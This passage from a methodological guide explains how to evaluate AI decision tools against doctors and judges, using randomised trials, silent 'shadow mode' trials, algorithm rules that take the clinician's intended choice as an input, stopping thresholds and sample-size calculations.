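With the advice, the doctor sent home one more patient who came to harm than she did without it. Needless admissions, meaning admissions of patients who would have been fine at home, are harder to count. But because patients were assigned to the groups at random, each group contains about the same number, *N*, who would have been fine at home. The doctor sent home 481 of these patients without the advice and 530 with it, so she needlessly admitted *N* − 481 and *N* − 530. Nobody knows *N*, but it cancels out when we subtract, so the advice prevented about 49 needless admissions.

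This works only if the advice affects patients solely through the doctor's decision. If she tells some of them what the AI predicted, they may behave differently at home. Patients therefore shouldn't know which group they are in. The doctor may also learn from the advice and use what she learned on patients whose advice she doesn't see, which would make the advice look less useful. Ben-Michael and colleagues reduced a similar risk by using only each person's first arrest in the study.

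The trial can only put bounds on how well the AI would do acting alone. This is because, in either group, when the AI would send a patient home but the doctor admits him, we can't observe how he would have done at home.

The bail results come from interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. The judge agreed with the risk score 5.6 percentage points more often when shown it, but the judge's error rate did not change significantly. Following the score alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge imposed.

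Whether that makes the judge better depends on how bad a needless demand is. For new crimes of any kind, the judge was better than the score alone if a needless demand counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who goes on to offend. Below that weight, the range was too wide to show which was better. The data did not favour the score at any weight the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

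Researchers can use the same data to test software that played no part in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, a language model from Meta, the facts that the risk score uses, and it too would have needlessly demanded cash more often than the judge did. Llama 3 is old, so this result is weak evidence about current models, but anyone could repeat the test with a newer one.

Under this method, a demand for cash bail counts as correct if the person would have offended without it, even if he pays and offends anyway. This limits the method's use for safety claims, because an evaluator who wants to know how many crimes a decision prevents also needs to know what happens to people after they receive cash bail.

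### Running the AI silently

Before using an AI's advice, a hospital can run a *silent trial*, also called shadow mode, in which the AI processes live cases but the staff don't see its output. *STEP* (2026), a paper on testing AI that reads tissue slides, mentions a review that found 75 such evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

Silent trials reveal faults that tests on old records miss. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, on live cases. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the format of the scans had changed. After the developers corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside hospital records, adds that a silent trial can expose a badly chosen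 test sample, such as one that excluded patients based on information that wasn't available when the model made its prediction.

For a comparison with people, the order of events matters:

1. Fix the version of the AI and the moment at which it decides.
2. Give it only the information available at that moment, before staff order tests or treatment because they are worried.
3. Store its decision where the staff can't see it.
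4. Ask the doctor for her decision, with a time stamp, after she has examined the patient as usual.
5. Follow the doctor's decision and record what happens to every patient.

A silent trial gives a full-information baseline without exposing anyone to the AI's mistakes. It also counts the disagreements, which an evaluator needs to calculate bounds and plan a trial. In the imaginary department, a silent trial of the model that sends everyone home would show 500 disagreements per 1,000 patients.

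A silent trial would not show who was right about those 500 patients, because the doctor admitted them all. It also can't show how people would respond to the AI. *DEPLOYR* argues that the final test of a model in healthcare is its causal effect on outcomes, and a model running silently doesn't affect them.

Live use can also reveal practical problems. The Nairobi study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, reports that slow computer systems often delayed the tool's advice once clinicians began using it, which nobody had noticed in earlier testing. The researchers also ran the tool silently for clinicians in the comparison group, so they could compare visits in which it gave a warning with visits in which it would have given one.

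Hospitals can often get permission for a silent trial more easily than for a live one. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an AI that ran in shadow mode in Britain's National Health Service, where local managers could approve the work as a service evaluation because it did not affect patients' care. However, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found inconsistent terms and reporting, and no formal guidance on silent evaluation in healthcare.

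### Using the human's intended choice

Once doctors record their decisions in advance, an algorithm can use those decisions as an input. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, prove that the best rule using both the patient's record and the doctor's intended choice does at least as well as the doctor, and at least as well as the best rule using the record alone. This is because a rule that has both inputs could always follow the doctor's choice or ignore it.

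In the emergency department, the best rule based only on the patients' identical records is to admit everyone, and 50 patients come to harm. If the algorithm also has the doctor's intended choice, it can infer which patients probably look ill. The best rule is then to do what she intends, and 44 come to harm.

The rule can also recommend the opposite of what the doctor intends. When the doctor who mistook loud complaints for illness made the decisions, 116 patients came to harm. A rule that always reverses her decisions reduces this to 44. Her judgement is useful input for the algorithm even though she misreads it herself. Stensrud and colleagues give a historical example in which the women people most wanted to protect would have been safer outside the elite maternity wards. Ignaz Semmelweis, a 19th-century physician, noticed that women died more often in those wards, where doctors came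 from autopsies with unwashed hands.

To find such a rule, an evaluator needs to know the risk of sending home the patients a doctor would admit, which the log doesn't contain. A trial that sent a random sample of patients home would measure the average risk, 11%. The original doctor would send half of them home, with a risk of 3.8%, so the risk for the other half is (11 − 0.5 × 3.8) ÷ 0.5 = 18.2%. Alternatively, the trial could record every doctor's intention before assigning the patients. Stensrud and colleagues describe a three-arm version for intensive care that randomly assigns patients to admission, no admission or whatever their doctor prefers.

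They also applied the method to records of 13,011 seriously ill patients at 48 British hospitals, to find who should go to intensive care within four hours. They used bed availability in place of a trial, because patients were more likely to be admitted promptly when more beds were free.

| Who or what decides | Estimated survival after seven days | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctors, as in the records** | 86% | 85–86% |
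| **Best rule from the record** | 93% | 40–100% |
| **Best rule from the record and the doctor's choice** | 97% | 77–100% |

The estimates are in the expected order, but both rules' intervals extend below the doctors' 86%. The proof applies to the true best rule, so a rule estimated from limited data may still be worse than the doctors. The analysis therefore illustrates the method but does not show that either rule would save lives.

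The rule may also stop working once doctors know about it. A doctor who expects the algorithm to correct her may take less care, or exaggerate her concern to get her way. Stensrud and colleagues suggest asking doctors what they would have done if they had not heard the study's results. Doctors may find that question hard to answer honestly after a few months, so a hospital should keep checking that their stated choices predict outcomes as they did in the trial.

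### Letting the AI make some decisions

Only a trial in which the AI decides some cases can fill in the missing outcomes. The car-loan lender did this by randomly assigning applications to staff or software. A hospital could assign patients the same way, but it would waste most of its effort on patients the doctor and the AI would treat identically.

A more efficient design has the doctor and the AI decide separately about every patient, with the doctor not seeing the AI's decision before she makes her own. If they agree, staff carry out that decision. If they disagree, staff follow one of the two decisions, chosen at random. Every patient therefore receives care that the doctor or the AI recommended.

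Random assignment is ethical only if there is real doubt about which side is right. For the model that sends everyone home, the bounds favor the doctor so heavily that no sensible ethics committee would approve sending ill-looking patients home. It might approve a trial limited to patients the AI would admit and the doctor would discharge, because the risks of a hospital stay are smaller. The result would support using the AI to catch patients the doctor might miss, but not to overrule her admissions.

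Safety work should come before the randomised trial. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* places three checks at the silent stage: whether the AI legally counts as a medical device, whether it works equally well across patient groups, and how it handles unusual inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants. *AI as an intervention* also treats silent trials as preparation for randomised ones, which are expensive, and says the final evaluation should measure both safety and the most important outcome.

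Doctors also need a veto for decisions that seem dangerous. If a doctor vetoes the AI's decision, the patient should stay in the AI's group for the analysis, because moving him would remove the AI's worst decisions from its record. The result then describes the AI combined with the doctors' veto, so the evaluator should also report what the AI's harm rate would be if every vetoed patient had come to harm.

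Before the trial begins, the hospital should write down what results would lead it to stop early. An independent committee can check the results at fixed points without sharing them with the doctors or developers. Repeated checks make a false finding more likely. If there is no real difference, a committee that checks five times and stops at the first result below the usual 5% threshold has about a 14% chance of declaring one. A common solution is to stop early only for a difference so large that chance would produce it less than once in 1,000 trials.

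That threshold is sensible for announcing a success but too slow for detecting harm. Suppose a committee had approved the trial of the model that sends everyone home. Among the patients on whom it disagrees with the doctor, 18.2% come to harm under the model and 5% under the doctor. The difference would typically reach the 1-in-1,000 level after about 130 patients on each side, when 17 more patients would have come to harm under the model than under the doctor. With a 1-in-100 threshold for harm, the trial would stop after about 80 patients on each side, with ten extra patients harmed. The same trial can use the stricter threshold for success and the looser one for harm.

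### What current guidance asks for

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators decide why they are testing and what they are measuring before they begin. The network is a group of governments that includes the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. Under its guidance, evaluators who use human baselines should validate them and make sure they are statistically robust. A power analysis can show whether a test has enough items. The guidance also recommends making test conditions as close to real use as is practical.

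The paper covers only tests that software grades automatically and leaves out studies of how AI affects people's work. It is therefore a sound starting point for comparing a model with people on written questions, but offers little help with running a trial of AI in a hospital or court.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is more specific about people. As well as who took part, developers should report:

- how much time participants had, and how much they used
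- what resources they could use, such as the internet or specialist software
- what rewards they had for doing well
- how the human test differed from the AI's
- the uncertainty in the human scores

A developer who has no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. The standard also asks developers to state which results would have proved their conclusions wrong and whether they registered these in advance.

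*STREAM* concerns tests of dangerous abilities, where a badly run human baseline makes a model look more dangerous than it is. In a safety claim, the same mistake makes the model look safer than it is. Rushed, poorly paid participants without their usual tools make more errors, so the AI appears to do better than people because of the test conditions. The standard's criteria for human baselines don't cover what the participants would have known at work, and anyone claiming that an AI is safer than people should add this.

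### How many cases are needed

Suppose the hospital tests the more promising model from earlier, which has a bedside monitor reading that separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones. The hospital hopes to show that harms would fall from 44 to 35 per 1,000 patients. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level, the number needed on each side is:

**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

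Here p₁ is the share of patients harmed under the doctor's decisions and p₂ is the share harmed under the model's. If the hospital randomises every patient, p₁ is 4.4% and p₂ is 3.5%.

Randomising only the patients on whom the doctor and this model disagree makes the difference in harm much easier to see. They disagree on 100 patients per 1,000. Half are low-risk patients she would admit, and half are high-risk patients she would send home. Of these 100 patients, 12.5 would come to harm under her decisions and 3.5 under the model's.

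| Design | Harmed under the doctor's decisions | Harmed under the model's decisions | Patients randomised | Patients in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Randomise everyone** | 4.4% | 3.5% | 14,700 | 14,700 |
| **Randomise only disagreements** | 12.5% | 3.5% | 278 | 2,780 |

The second trial needs about a fifth as many patients, and a random draw affects the care of only 278 of them. A silent trial beforehand would show how often the two sides disagree.

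The number of patients needed depends on a guess about how much the model would reduce harm. If the model would cut harm among the disputed patients only from 12.5% to 8%, the hospital would need about 710 of them in each group, five times as many. It should therefore plan for the smallest improvement that would justify using the model, not the one the developer hopes for.

Randomising doctors instead of patients also requires a larger trial, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. The usual correction multiplies the number of patients by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of patients per doctor and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are. With 100 patients per doctor and a ρ of just 0.01, the trial has to be about twice as large. Reading studies have a similar limit. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists all read cases from the same set of 324 patients,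 so recruiting more radiologists would have reduced only part of the uncertainty.

### A claim the trial would support

Suppose the hospital runs the trial with 2,800 patients and the model does about as well as expected. The hospital could then write:

> Over six months, we enrolled 2,800 consecutive adults in our emergency department, excluding those who needed immediate resuscitation. Our 24 doctors examined patients as usual and recorded whether they would admit them, without seeing the model's decision. Version 2.1 of the model used the patient's record and ten minutes of monitor readings, taken before the doctors ordered any tests. The doctors and the model agreed on 2,520 patients. For the other 280, a random draw determined whose decision we followed. Serious harm occurred within 14 days in 17 of the 140 patients assigned to the doctors' decisions and 5 of the 140 assigned to the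 model's. Assessors who did not know the assignments identified harms from later medical records and a telephone call to every patient or family. Across all patients, we estimate that 35 per 1,000 would come to harm under the model's decisions and 44 under the doctors', a difference of 9 (95% confidence interval 2 to 15). Doctors vetoed two of the model's decisions. If both patients would otherwise have come to harm, the model's figure would be 36. This result concerns the decision to admit adults in our department, where doctors still examined and treated every patient. We did not test the model without doctors or in other hospitals.

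If the hospital has room for only one sentence, it could write, "When our doctors and the model disagreed about admitting a patient, fewer patients came to harm if we followed the model."
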